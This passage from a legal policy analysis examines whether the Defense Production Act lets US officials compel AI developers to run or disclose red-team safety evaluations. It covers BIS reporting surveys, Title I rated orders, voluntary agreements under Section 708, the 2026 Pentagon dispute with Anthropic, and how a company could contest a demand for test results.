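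The phrase "the keeping of such records" clearly applies to future records. BIS could order a developer to save the prompts, answers and model version whenever it runs a biological test. The order would have no effect on a developer that ran no such tests. Officials could also abuse the order by requiring a record of "the success rate over 100 attempts", which would tell the company how many attempts to make.

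Section 705 does not explicitly mention requiring a developer to run a specified test. The government would have to argue that the power to require a report includes the power to require the test it describes.

Requiring a new test is a bigger step than requiring existing results, even when the test is easy to run. A developer with an automated set of test questions might run it on a new model in an afternoon, with less effort than a manufacturer needs to sort three years of invoices. But the invoices already exist, whereas a test result depends on which prompts the testers choose, how often they repeat them, whether they switch off the safeguards and how they grade the answers. BIS would be setting a testing standard if it made those choices itself, and it could not easily compare the results if it left them to each company.

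### The argument for a power to order tests

The government's argument would run roughly as follows:

1. Section 705 lets the President require reports that are "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act.
2. Writing a report can take work, including the work of producing figures that the company did not have.
3. Running a test is another kind of work that produces figures.
4. The President may therefore require a report that the company can write only by running a test.

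The opening premise comes from the statute, and decades of surveys support the claim that preparing a report can take work. But the argument wrongly treats running a test as the same kind of work. An accountant who adds up last year's sales is describing what the company did, while a biologist who spends a week trying to get a model to explain a laboratory technique is creating new events to describe. If any work that produces a figure counted as preparing a report, BIS could tell a steelmaker to build a trial furnace and report its output.

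The government could answer that many AI tests cost much less than a trial furnace, and that the word "appropriate" is enough to rule out unreasonable demands. That is a sensible limit on a power to require tests, but the government would still have to show that Section 705 grants that power.

Two other provisions offer slight support for requiring new tests. Section 704 lets the President issue orders he considers "appropriate to carry out this Act". A court would probably read that as a way to use the act's existing powers, not as a source of new ones. Section 107 tells the President to take "appropriate actions" to assure that critical technology is available from reliable sources. Its examples are steps the government takes itself, such as stockpiling parts and limiting who may bid for a contract, so a requirement that a private company test its product would fit poorly among them.

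The government could also cite Mehra, who accepts that a President could make developers "evaluate and train" their models to counter cyberattacks on defense networks. An order to train a model goes further than an order to test one. But she does not say which section of the act would support such an order, so her concession is weak evidence about Section 705.

### How Congress orders tests when it wants them

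Congress has often required companies to test their products or emissions, and it has generally said so.

The clearest example is Section 4 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which covers industrial chemicals and requires manufacturers subject to it to "conduct tests and submit information". The Environmental Protection Agency uses this power when existing data are insufficient, according to its *Industry Testing Requirements under TSCA Section 4*. The law's table of contents in the U.S. Code (2020) lists separate sections for testing, reporting, and inspections and subpoenas.

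Section 114 of the Clean Air Act (*Recordkeeping, inspections, monitoring, and entry*) is an especially useful comparison because its wording closely resembles Section 705's. It lets the EPA require a company to keep "such records" and "make such reports", and separately to "sample such emissions". Section 308 of the Clean Water Act draws the same distinction for wastewater. For vehicle makers, Section 208 of the Clean Air Act (*42 USC 7542*) lists a duty to "perform tests" alongside duties to make reports and provide information.

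Pesticide law instead ties demands for data to the registration a company needs to sell a pesticide. The EPA can issue a "data call-in" if it decides it needs more data to keep a registration in effect. *ICR Attachment B*, part of an EPA paperwork filing, identifies section 3(c)(2)(B) of the pesticide statute as the source of this power. After a call-in, the registrant must show that it is taking steps to "secure the additional data", which often means running new studies. A company that refuses risks losing the right to sell the product, but BIS has no comparable permit to suspend if an AI developer refuses.

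Drug law separates reports from studies most explicitly. Since 2007, Section 505(o)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) require a company to "conduct a postapproval study" of a serious risk, but only if the FDA first determines that reports of side effects and its own monitoring would not be sufficient. Given that condition, Congress evidently did not regard a study as a kind of report.

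| Statute | Words on testing | Words on reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic Substances Control Act, Section 4 | "conduct tests" | "submit information" |
| Clean Air Act, Section 114 | "sample such emissions" | "make such reports" |
| Clean Air Act, Section 208 | "perform tests" | "make reports and provide information" |
| Clean Water Act, Section 308 | "sample such effluents" | "make such reports" |
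| Pesticide data call-ins | "secure the additional data" | In a separate section |
| Post-approval drug studies | "conduct a postapproval study" | In a separate subsection |
| Defense Production Act, Section 705 | None | "require such reports" |

Testing laws also tend to cover practical matters that Section 705 does not. Before ordering a test under its main chemical-testing power, the EPA must find that it lacks enough information to judge a chemical's effects and that testing is necessary. It must specify the method, after considering the cost and the availability of laboratories and staff. Companies that make the same chemical may appoint one of them to test for all. A company that relies on another's results may have to pay a fair share of the cost, generally for at least five years after the other company submits them. If BIS ordered four developers to run the same biological test,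 Section 705 would not determine whether they could share the work or who should pay for it.

The government has some reasonable replies. Section 705 dates from 1950, before Congress wrote any of these testing provisions, so its drafters could not have been following a drafting practice that developed later. Section 208 of the Clean Air Act is headed "Information collection", which suggests that Congress can regard testing as a way to collect information. In a 1986 regulation in the eCFR, the EPA also claimed a power that its statute did not spell out, an "implied authority" to make enforceable agreements under which companies would test chemicals.

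None of these replies is strong enough. Congress amended Section 705 in 2003, when testing laws were common, to say that officials may "obtain information" for industry studies, but it did not add a power to order tests. The provision under Section 208's heading still mentions tests separately. The EPA claimed its implied authority only where companies agreed to the testing, and under a statute that already let it order tests by rule.

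In 1998 the FDA issued a rule requiring companies to study certain drugs in children, although it had no express power to do so. A federal district court struck the rule down in *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. FDA* (2002), holding that the agency had exceeded its authority. In December 2003 Congress passed a law requiring pediatric assessments, the same month it added the sentence on industry studies to the DPA. The comparison is imperfect, because the court relied partly on an incentive program that Congress had already created for pediatric research. But the case shows that judges may refuse to infer a testing power even when the agency has a good reason to want the tests.

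The enforcement clause of Section 705 also suggests that the government can require only existing results, since it lets a court order only testimony and documents. The Clean Air Act's subpoena clause, as printed by govinfo, covers witnesses and papers, while that act's testing powers are in other sections. To compel a new test under Section 706 of the DPA, the government would still have to identify a provision that required the test.

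Lawmakers can also explicitly require AI developers to run tests. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Section 705 has no such requirement, and the better reading is that it does not let the government order a new test. A contrary reading would also invite a challenge under the major questions doctrine, since officials could use it to order experiments in any industry with a link to defense. The government might instead try to obtain a test by using its separate power under Title I to compel a contract.

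### Inspecting a model as "property"

Officials might avoid the problem by running the test themselves. Section 705 lets them inspect a person's "premises or property", and a model's weights usually belong to its developer. The government could argue that running a model is the only useful way to inspect it, since examining the weights alone reveals almost nothing.

This argument is better than the one based on "reports" because the government would choose the prompts, supply the testers and grade the answers, and the company would mainly have to provide access. The company could keep the weights on its own computers and let officials work from a terminal in its offices.

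The Clean Air Act suggests that a power to inspect does not include a power to test. Section 114 lets officials "inspect any monitoring equipment" and separately lets them "sample any emissions" that the company itself must sample. Congress would not have needed the second power if inspecting a factory already included testing its emissions. Running a model to see what it produces is closer to sampling emissions than to inspecting equipment.

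A developer could also object to what officials would need for a useful test, which might include a version of the model without safeguards. If the company already has one for its own tests, officials could ask to inspect it as property. Otherwise, they would be asking the company to make one, and a power to inspect property does not naturally include a power to have property made.

The choice of testers might raise another problem, because BIS would probably need outside experts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, help assess models under the voluntary program of June 2026. These centers have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. But Section 705 does not mention contractors, whereas the Clean Water Act expressly allows an "authorized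 contractor" to carry out inspections. A company might reasonably refuse to admit outside testers until BIS explained its authority to send them.

Observing a test is legally safer for the government than running one. If a developer had already scheduled a week of cyber tests, officials could ask to attend and read the model's answers as they appeared. They would be inspecting the premises and the records, and the company would do nothing it had not already planned. This would not work if the developer had no tests planned.

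The June 2026 program avoids these questions because developers give access voluntarily. But the program could make a compulsory inspection for hacking ability harder, because a developer could argue that the National Security Agency already has adequate data. That objection would not apply to an inspection for biological risk, which the program's benchmark does not measure.

### Whether the 2023 order required tests

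Early coverage of the 2023 order often described it as a testing requirement. ExecutiveGov (2023), a trade publication, reported that developers would have to "conduct and disclose the results of safety tests". The text in the Federal Register supports only the claim about disclosure.

The order's interim duty covered "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on the listed dangers. The word "any" included failed, informal and embarrassing tests as well as those a company might choose to publish, but "has conducted" limited the duty to tests that had taken place.

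The later duty, to report each model's performance in tests based on NIST's guidance, was less clear. It might have required a company to report such tests only if it ran them, or it might have required every company to run them, because otherwise there would be no performance to report. Supporters of the stricter reading could add that, under the looser one, a developer might escape the duty by ignoring the guidance.

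The milder reading fits the text better. The order required companies "to provide" information, reports or records. Its drafters used more direct language when they wanted someone to carry out a project, such as when they told the Defense and Homeland Security Departments to "conduct, and complete" a pilot project on using AI to find software flaws. They could have used the same verb if they had wanted developers to conduct red-team tests.

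BIS seems to have understood its proposed rule in the same way. In the Federal Register, it said it needed to know how companies "have tested" their models. The 30-day deadline for responses also suited existing results, since it was hardly long enough to recruit novices and biologists, run a careful study and grade the answers. BIS's estimate of about 333 hours of work per company also seems too low to include new tests. A single biological study in which 40 people each spent ten hours would take 400 hours before anyone wrote a report.

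But BIS had reserved the right to ask about other subjects, so an official could have included a demand for a new test among the questions. The rule could not have made that demand lawful, because BIS can demand only what the statute allows.

### The incentive not to test

If the government can collect only existing results, a developer can avoid reporting a danger by not looking for it. Suppose a biological test would cost $1 million and the developer values the knowledge at $3 million. It would run the test. Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a bad result, and that reporting one would cost the company $10 million in delays, leaks and lawsuits. The expected cost of reporting is:

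0.3 × $10 million = $3 million

The test now has an expected cost of $4 million, more than the knowledge is worth, so the developer skips it. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a reporting duty could leave both the developer and the government knowing less.

The effect is probably modest for the best-known tests. Large developers have promised to run them, customers ask about them, and a company that sells a powerful model in Europe may have to run them by law. Developers are more tempted to skip optional tests, such as one that gives the model better tools or removes its safeguards. A developer might also test less thoroughly, or discuss its findings without writing them down.

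BIS could reduce the problem without ordering a test, most simply by requiring a company that ran no test to say so. The company already knows whether it ran one, so the demand falls within "information". BIS's proposed rule contained a similar measure, the quarterly "affirmation of no applicable activities". If a company disclosed that nobody had tested a model for biological risk, a defense buyer could decide not to use the model until someone had.

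BIS would need to word its questions carefully, because its proposed definition of red-teaming covered only "a structured testing effort". A developer whose staff had informally tried dangerous prompts might truthfully say that it had run no red-team test. BIS should therefore also ask about informal attempts and tests by outside firms. It could also ask what the developer had learned from its users, since records of misuse may reveal dangers that no one had tested for.

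Better protection for the results would also encourage testing. In the example, if strict confidentiality cut the cost of reporting a bad result to $5 million, the expected cost would fall to $1.5 million. The test would then cost $2.5 million in all, and the developer would run it. A bad result could still cost the company money, because it might feel obliged to delay its product.

### A draft questionnaire

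Suppose BIS is studying whether frontier models are secure enough for defense software and whether the country needs more capacity to respond to biological attacks. It drafts six questions for a dozen developers. Suppose also that each topic falls within a genuine study. The marks below concern only the difference between reporting existing results and running new tests.

| Item | Mark | Reason |
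|---|---|---|
| 1. Attach every report from the past year on whether your model could help a novice make a biological weapon. | Secure | The reports exist, and they are "information". |
| 2. State whether you have tested the model's ability to attack computer networks. If not, say so and explain why. | Secure | The company knows the answer without running anything. |
| 3. From your saved test logs, calculate how often the model wrote a working attack on a software flaw. | Secure | Counting results is ordinary work for a "report". |
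| 4. In any future cyber test, repeat each task 20 times and keep the transcripts. | Arguable | BIS can require the records, but the repetition is an instruction on how to test. |
| 5. Have a biologist grade 200 saved answers on the attached scale. | Arguable | The answers exist, but the expert judgment does not. |
| 6. Put the attached 500 biological questions to a version without safeguards, ten times each, and report the results. | Probably beyond the power | The company would have to run a new experiment to government specifications. |

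BIS could easily fix the item on future cyber tests by deleting the instruction to repeat each task. It would still receive the transcripts and could see how many attempts the company had made.

The item on saved answers is the closest call. The government could compare the biologist to an accountant who values a company's old machines for a survey, since both apply expert judgment to something that already exists. The developer could reply that grading is half of a red-team test, so BIS is asking it to finish a test. If a biologist needed 20 minutes for each answer, the work would take about 67 hours, which is not outrageous for a large developer. The government should probably win the argument, but BIS could avoid it by asking for the answers and hiring its own biologist to grade them.

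The final item would require far more work. It would produce 5,000 answers, and a biologist spending 20 minutes on each would need almost 1,700 hours to grade them, about five times what BIS expected each company to spend on its reports in a year. Even if software could grade them in minutes, the company would still be running an experiment it had not chosen.

BIS could replace that item with a question the company can answer from what it already knows: "Have you run these or similar questions on a version without safeguards? If so, attach the results. If not, state whether you plan to, how long it would take and what it would cost." A developer could lawfully answer that it had no results and no plans. Officials would then know which model lacked the test and roughly what the test would cost, and could offer to pay for it.

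## Whether compulsory contracts under Title I could require evaluations

If a developer has not run a test that officials want, the government can offer to pay for one, and Title I of the DPA may let it require the company to accept the work. A contract has an advantage over a survey under Section 705 because officials could specify the questions, the number of attempts and the grading scale in the order. Section 705 probably does not let them dictate how a company runs a test.

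### The two powers in Section 101

Title I's main provision is Section 101, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*. It lets the President require companies to perform contracts that promote the national defense ahead of their other work, and require any person "he finds to be capable" to accept such a contract. It also lets him allocate services, materials and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. Congress added services to the allocation power in 1991.

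Section 101 excludes contracts of employment. The government could therefore place a rated order with a company that tests AI models for biological risk, but could not use the section to make one of the company's biologists take a federal job.

The Defense Department uses the priority power to rate about 300,000 contracts a year "DO," according to *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker 2021). A DO order takes precedence over commercial work, and a DX order takes precedence over both. If a red-team company has promised a bank a test by June 3, then receives a DO order for the same date and cannot do both on time, the bank has to wait.

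Each order must also support an approved program. Under Executive Order 13603, the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security must first find in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. A test of military software would need this finding from the Secretary of Defense, while a test of whether a model could help terrorists make a pathogen would probably need it from the Secretary of Homeland Security.

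### What officials could order

Some orders would be easy to defend. Cloud companies sell computing time every day, so an agency that wanted to run its own tests could place a rated order for it. An agency could also require a company that sells red-team testing to put a government test first. But neither order would give officials access to a model that its developer kept private. They would need to order either access to the model or a completed test from the developer.

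Rozenshtein notes that the act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item. Developers test their models while developing them, so an evaluation is plausibly a service, at least if the President has designated frontier AI a critical technology. Evaluations would then fall within the subject matter of Section 101, but that would not establish that a company must perform a service it has never sold.

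Section 101(b) probably would not prevent the government from compelling a contract for evaluations. It requires a finding that a material is scarce and essential to national defense before these powers can be used to control the material's general distribution in the civilian market. Giving a few officials access to a model would not control its distribution to the public.

### Grounds for refusing an order

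The Commerce Department's rules require a company to accept a rated order unless an exception applies. *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), section 700.13 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the exceptions. A company has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, and must give reasons if it refuses. It may have only six hours to answer some emergency orders.

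A company that cannot meet the delivery date must reject the order but offer the earliest date it can meet. It may also choose to reject an order on several other grounds, some of which could apply to AI testing:

| Ground for refusal | Example involving an AI model |
|---|---|
| The buyer will not meet "regularly established terms of sale or payment" | Officials want to try prompts that the developer's usual terms forbid |
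| The order is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed" | The developer does not sell red-team tests |
| The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years | Only the developer's own testers use a version without safeguards |
| The buyer, other than the US government, makes the item or performs the service itself | A defense contractor with its own red team orders a test from a rival |

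A developer may not be able to rely on the second ground. A frontier developer does perform red-team tests, though for itself and not for customers, so an official could argue that this ground does not apply. The developer could reply that the rule is about customers' orders, so "performed" means performed for customers. That reading is more natural, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

A developer that has sold some of its testing work, for example by testing an insurance company's AI system for a fee, could not easily claim that it does not offer the service. The rules also forbid companies from using these exceptions to discriminate among customers.

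All these grounds for refusal apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department could tell a developer to accept an order it could normally refuse. The developer would then have to argue that the statute itself does not allow the order.

### Whether a company must supply what it does not sell

Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, doubts that the statute clearly requires companies to accept new contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. Section 101 refers to performance "under contracts or orders", which could mean contracts that a company already has, but it then refers to "acceptance", which suggests new ones. Baker found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security seemed to think companies must accept new contracts even for such products. If Congress intends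 that, he argues, it "ought to be clearly stated in the law".

The government has the better argument that Title I covers new contracts in general, because a company cannot meaningfully accept a contract it has already signed. Whether it also covers products that a company does not normally sell is a closer question. The words "capable of their performance" refer to what a company can do, and a developer with an in-house red team can certainly run a test. But capability is a very loose limit. A bank's programmers are probably capable of writing a video game, and it would be surprising if Congress had meant to let the President order one from them for military training.

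Pandemic orders did not settle whether Title I can compel a company to do work it does not ordinarily do. General Motors made ventilators under a rated order although it did not ordinarily produce medical devices, which appears to support the broad view. But Baker points out that General Motors and Ford worked with companies that already made ventilators, and he concludes that officials resolved such questions case by case. A court asked to enforce an order for unfamiliar work would also consider the Supreme Court's refusal to read a tariff power into general statutory language.

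A company doing unfamiliar work might also worry about lawsuits. In Baker's view, the liability shield in Section 707 does not cover tort claims, such as those from people injured by a product. Suppose the government ordered a developer to create a version of its model without safeguards, and a thief then used it to hurt someone. The developer could not be sure the shield would protect it from the victim's lawsuit.

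### The need to pay

A company bears the cost of answering a survey, but a rated order is a purchase, so the government pays. According to Baker, nothing in the act requires a company to accept less than fair market value. But the company may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one. A developer that has never sold a custom red-team test has no comparable order, so it and the government might argue about the price before they argued about whether the order was legal.

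The cost could also determine which agency placed the order. If a biological test needed 1,700 hours of expert grading at $150 an hour, the grading alone would cost $255,000, more than two-fifths of BIS's annual budget for its whole survey program. The Defense Department could afford the test much more easily, and would have a clearer reason to buy it if it planned to use the model.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

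The government's best-known threat to use Title I against an AI developer was over limits on how a model could be used, not over testing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms for the Defense Department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

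The department said that it needed the model for every lawful purpose and that a supplier should not have a veto over military decisions. Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might instead use the DPA to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. The government appears never to have issued a DPA order.

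The two sides therefore did not have to litigate a DPA order. Rozenshtein, writing the day after the meeting, set out the arguments they would probably have made. The government could argue that Claude without the contractual restrictions was the same model on different terms, and that the allocation power lets the President set the "conditions" on which a company provides a service. Anthropic could argue that the restrictions were part of the service, so the government was demanding a product the company did not offer to anyone.

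In its later order, the court found that the restrictions were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, which supports the claim that the model would have been the same without them. But the order also shows that the two restrictions had been in the department's terms from the start, so Anthropic could have called them "regularly established terms of sale".

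Charlie Bullock told Rozenshtein that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, expected the government to lose. He told Grantham-Philips that officials had never used the act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make a company supply a product it considered unsafe.

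The allocation power is hard to interpret partly because Presidents have seldom used it since the Korean War, when officials used it to divide metals such as copper between military and civilian buyers. Baker described its wording as something "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". The statute's word "conditions" fits rules about who may have the copper and for what purpose. Using it to rewrite a supplier's terms would extend the power considerably, though the text does not rule it out.

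Rozenshtein thought the government would have more trouble defending a different demand, that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in safeguards, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could argue that retraining is the "development" of a critical technology item and so a service. He compared the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A federal magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts. The government would have a stronger position under the DPA, which expressly grants a power to compel, than it had under the general statute it used against Apple. But a court might still hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its own product.

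The lawsuits that followed concerned the supply chain designations. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge noted that Hegseth's proposal to use the DPA implied that the company was essential to national security, not a threat to it. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. The majority found the designation reasonable because an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still undecided on November 20, when Morse assessed its chances in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels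 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026).

### Access to a model compared with new work

The most useful distinction in this dispute for testing is between existing products and new ones. If officials ordered priority access to a model already on sale, they would be asking for what other customers get, only sooner. Ordering the developer's staff to design and run a new biological test would mean asking for work the company may never have sold.

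Even a request for access alone can conflict with a developer's usual terms. If those terms forbade anyone to seek instructions for making a weapon, officials could not test for biological risk without an exception. They would then be asking for the same model on different terms, as the Pentagon did in February. Their request would be easier to justify than the Pentagon's, because they would want to measure a danger rather than use the model in a way the developer considered unsafe. But the developer could still cite its established terms, and the government might have to rely on the largely untested allocation power.

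An unreleased model is harder to obtain, because the developer can call it "an item not supplied". That argument weakens once the company gives selected partners access. A version without safeguards is even harder to obtain. If the developer keeps one for its own testers, it can cite the exception for items it makes for its own use. If no such version exists, officials would be asking the developer to make one, which comes close to forced retraining.

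The government may be able to learn much of what it wants to know through access alone. According to the district court, the Defense Department and cloud companies run their own security tests and evaluations of each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these evaluations, and only responds to the department's feedback and requests. The department obtained this arrangement as a customer, without a compulsory order. If an agency with capable testers could order access, it would therefore have little reason to order an evaluation from the developer, where its legal position is weakest.

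### Voluntary agreements under Section 708

Section 708 of the act also allows the President to help companies make voluntary agreements and plans of action for national defense. Companies that take part receive protection from the civil and criminal antitrust enforcement they could otherwise face for coordinating with competitors.

As Baker describes, FEMA sponsored such an agreement in August 2020 so that companies could coordinate the production and distribution of medical supplies during the pandemic. The agency's head found the agreement necessary to help provide for the national defense. The Attorney General, after consulting the Federal Trade Commission, found that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose.

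AI developers could use a similar agreement to share red-team results. If one company discovered a series of prompts that made its model explain how to produce a nerve agent, it could warn the others, which could then test the prompts on their own models. The companies might also agree on common test questions or divide up an expensive set of tests. Officials could take part and receive the results without having to prove a right to them under Section 705 or Title I.

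Antitrust protection would probably matter little for a warning about a dangerous prompt, since sharing it hardly restricts competition. It would matter more if the companies agreed to delay releasing their models until all had passed a certain test. Such an agreement might make the models safer, but it would also limit what customers could buy and when, so the Attorney General would have good reason to examine it closely.

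The protection covers only activities that the sponsoring agency approves. An agreement to exchange cyberattack results would not protect companies that also discussed their prices. Meetings to carry out the agreement must normally be public, though the agency can close them to protect trade secrets or confidential business information, as FEMA did. A group of AI developers would almost certainly ask for closed meetings too, because discussing publicly how to defeat their safeguards would help attackers.

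Baker thinks Section 708 is so confusingly written that it discourages use. A more basic limit is that agreements under it are voluntary. A developer with embarrassing results could stay out, and one that joined could still refuse any test it hadn't promised to run.

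## How a company could contest a demand for test results

A developer that stays out of a voluntary agreement may still receive a compulsory demand under Section 705. Suppose BIS writes to a dozen developers on March 2. It gives each until April 1 to hand over the results and full transcripts of every test in the past year that examined whether its models can attack computer networks. A developer that objects can ask BIS to narrow the demand, refuse and wait for the government to act, comply under protest, or sue before the deadline.

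### Choosing a response

The developer should nearly always start by asking BIS to narrow the demand, because a judge may later expect it to have tried. In 1947 the Federal Trade Commission ordered salt producers to file detailed reports on whether they were still obeying an earlier decree about pricing. Two companies replied that the Commission had no power to demand the reports, but never asked it to narrow the order. They lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Court would not consider whether the order was too burdensome for them, because they had never raised the problem with the Commission.

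A developer should therefore tell BIS in writing how many transcripts it has, what producing them would cost and what an attacker could do with them. BIS might accept a summary instead. But asking does not suspend the deadline, and BIS generally extends deadlines by no more than two weeks, so the developer would probably have until mid-April at the latest.

If BIS will not compromise, the company can refuse to comply and keep the file until a judge rules. Two newspaper publishers did this in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946). They refused to obey subpoenas from the official who enforced the federal wage law, so he had to go to court, where they could object. A subpoena under Section 705 works in much the same way, since a company risks contempt only if it disobeys the judge's order.

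The criminal penalty makes refusal riskier. It covers a willful failure to answer the survey itself, so the government could in theory prosecute without issuing a subpoena. BIS seems to have relied on correspondence instead, and prosecutors would have little to gain from charging a company that had explained its objections, answered the questions it accepted and promised to obey a court. Still, few executives would want to risk prosecution to test whether an honest legal disagreement is a defense.

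Complying under protest removes that danger. Rozenshtein, citing Bullock, thought Anthropic would most likely do this if it resisted a formal order from the Pentagon. Because of the criminal penalties, it would comply and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can sometimes grant within days. This approach works much less well against a demand for secrets than against an order to provide a service. A judge can stop work on a service, but officials told to return the transcripts would already have read them. A developer using this approach would need to seek the restraining order before April 1, or hand over a summary and keep the transcripts until the judge decided.

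A company can also sue without first handing over the results. Section 709's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the sections that let courts set aside unlawful agency action. The main obstacle is timing, because judges are often reluctant to review a demand before the government tries to enforce it, when the company could raise its objections. Because of the criminal penalty, the company can argue that waiting would expose its executives to prosecution.

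The salt companies made a similar complaint, fearing that the government would let a fine of $100 a day add up while it put off going to court. The justices did not decide whether a company in that situation could sue before the government did, but said they were not prepared to call courts "powerless" if the company had already tried to get the order clarified or modified.

Customers and rivals would also learn from a lawsuit that the company was fighting to keep its safety results from the government. A lawsuit would work better against a regulation than against a single survey. A regulation requiring quarterly reports would bind every large developer, so a trade association could challenge it for all of them, and no company would have to refuse a demand first.

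The government could go to court before the results are due. Section 706 of the Defense Production Act lets it ask for an injunction, without posting a bond, when it believes that a company "is about to" violate the act, for example because a developer has announced that it will not comply.

Most developers would do best to object in writing, hand over whatever they do not dispute, and make BIS issue a subpoena for the rest. Suing first makes sense only if officials threaten to prosecute them or inspect their offices instead of going to court.

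### The test for enforcing a demand

Under *Oklahoma Press* and *Morton Salt*, judges reviewing a demand for business records ask whether the agency has authority to make the inquiry, whether the demand is definite enough, and whether the information is reasonably relevant. They do not ask whether the demand is wise, and the agency does not need probable cause to believe that anyone broke the law. Sworn statements from officials can be enough to make the government's initial case, according to Mass Legal Services' summary of *U.S. v. Comley*, a case about an agency subpoena. A BIS official might therefore only have to swear that the bureau was studying the security of AI models and needed the results.

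A developer could challenge BIS's authority by arguing that Congress never allowed it to collect safety results. But the developer might not be able to avoid answering by claiming to be outside the defense industry. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling*, newspaper publishers wanted a court to decide whether the federal wage law covered them before they produced any records. The Supreme Court held that the official enforcing the law could demand the records to determine whether it did. A developer might likewise have to tell BIS who its customers were before it could argue that none of them were connected to defense.

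Both sides could cite *Morton Salt* on BIS's past practice. The salt companies argued that the Commission had never used its power this way and could demand reports only for general economic surveys. The Court answered that an agency does not lose a power by leaving it unused, which helps BIS if a developer objects that safety reporting is new. But it added that officials cannot acquire a power just because nobody challenged their use of it. BIS's decades of unchallenged surveys therefore do not prove that it may collect red-team results.

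The Court also said that the Commission could have acted out of "official curiosity" alone. A developer can distinguish that remark, because the Commission was checking whether companies obeyed the law, and BIS enforces no AI safety law under the DPA. The distinction is sound but may not help much, because the Court noted in *Oklahoma Press* that courts had often approved "general or statistical investigations" authorized by Congress, and an industry study is one of those.

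### Full transcripts compared with a summary

Suppose officials demand all 40,000 transcripts of a developer's cyberattack tests from a given period. The demand is definite because it specifies the kind of test and the period. It is also relevant because officials could use the transcripts to check whether the company had graded its model too generously.

The number of transcripts would be a poor ground for objecting. The subpoenas in *Oklahoma Press* covered every payroll ledger, time sheet and time card over a period of years, and the Court thought they "more than" met the requirements. It also cited an earlier case enforcing a subpoena for fifteen months of a corporation's letters, telegrams and account books. Later decisions citing the Eighth Circuit's *Adams v. Federal Trade Commission* (1961) repeat that breadth alone does not defeat a subpoena for relevant material.

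The developer would do better to argue that BIS does not need the dangerous details of the test results. *Oklahoma Press* requires a demand to be "adequate, but not excessive" for its purpose. BIS can learn that a model broke into 37 of 200 test networks without having the exact prompts used, and each extra copy of those prompts increases the risk of theft. The company could offer a random sample of 500 transcripts and let officials read the most sensitive ones at its offices. A judge would probably enforce the demand in some form, but might well accept an arrangement like this if BIS could not explain why it needed more.

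A developer would find it much harder to contest a demand for a summary. If BIS asked for the number of attempts and successes in each test, the developer could object to BIS's authority but would struggle to argue that the request was too burdensome. Vague wording could still be a problem, because a request to "describe any concerns about the model" might cover every worried message an employee sent. The developer would know what to look for if BIS instead asked it to "list each test in which the model gained control of a computer."

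The Supreme Court also recognized a limit on what counts as a report. One salt company warned that the Commission might next require carmakers to file cars with their reports. The Court called this example "extravagant" and said the Commission's power would stop well short of it. A developer could cite that passage if BIS told it to attach the model's weights to its test report, since the weights, like the cars, are the product itself.

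### Review before punishment, and inspectors at the door

The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, entitles a company to have a neutral decision-maker consider its objections before the government punishes it for refusing a demand for records. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records and show them to any police officer who asked. A hotel operator who refused could go to jail for six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5–4 to strike down the duty to show the records on demand, because operators had no chance to take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before being punished.

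The ruling places little burden on the government. A judge has to review a demand only if the business objects, and police can satisfy the rule with an administrative subpoena, which does not require probable cause. The ruling also did not change the duty to keep the records, so it would not help a developer that objected to preserving its transcripts.

Section 705's subpoena procedure fits *Patel* well because a company can object in court before it risks contempt. Prosecuting a company for ignoring a questionnaire would fit less well. SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Supreme Court, concluded that businesses must be able to question a subpoena's reasonableness "before suffering any penalties". A developer could argue that the same protection applies when the government prosecutes without first issuing a subpoena. Prosecutors would reply that the developer could have sued before the deadline,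 but that reply is much weaker if judges would have dismissed the suit as premature. BIS therefore has a good reason to issue a subpoena before anyone threatens prosecution.

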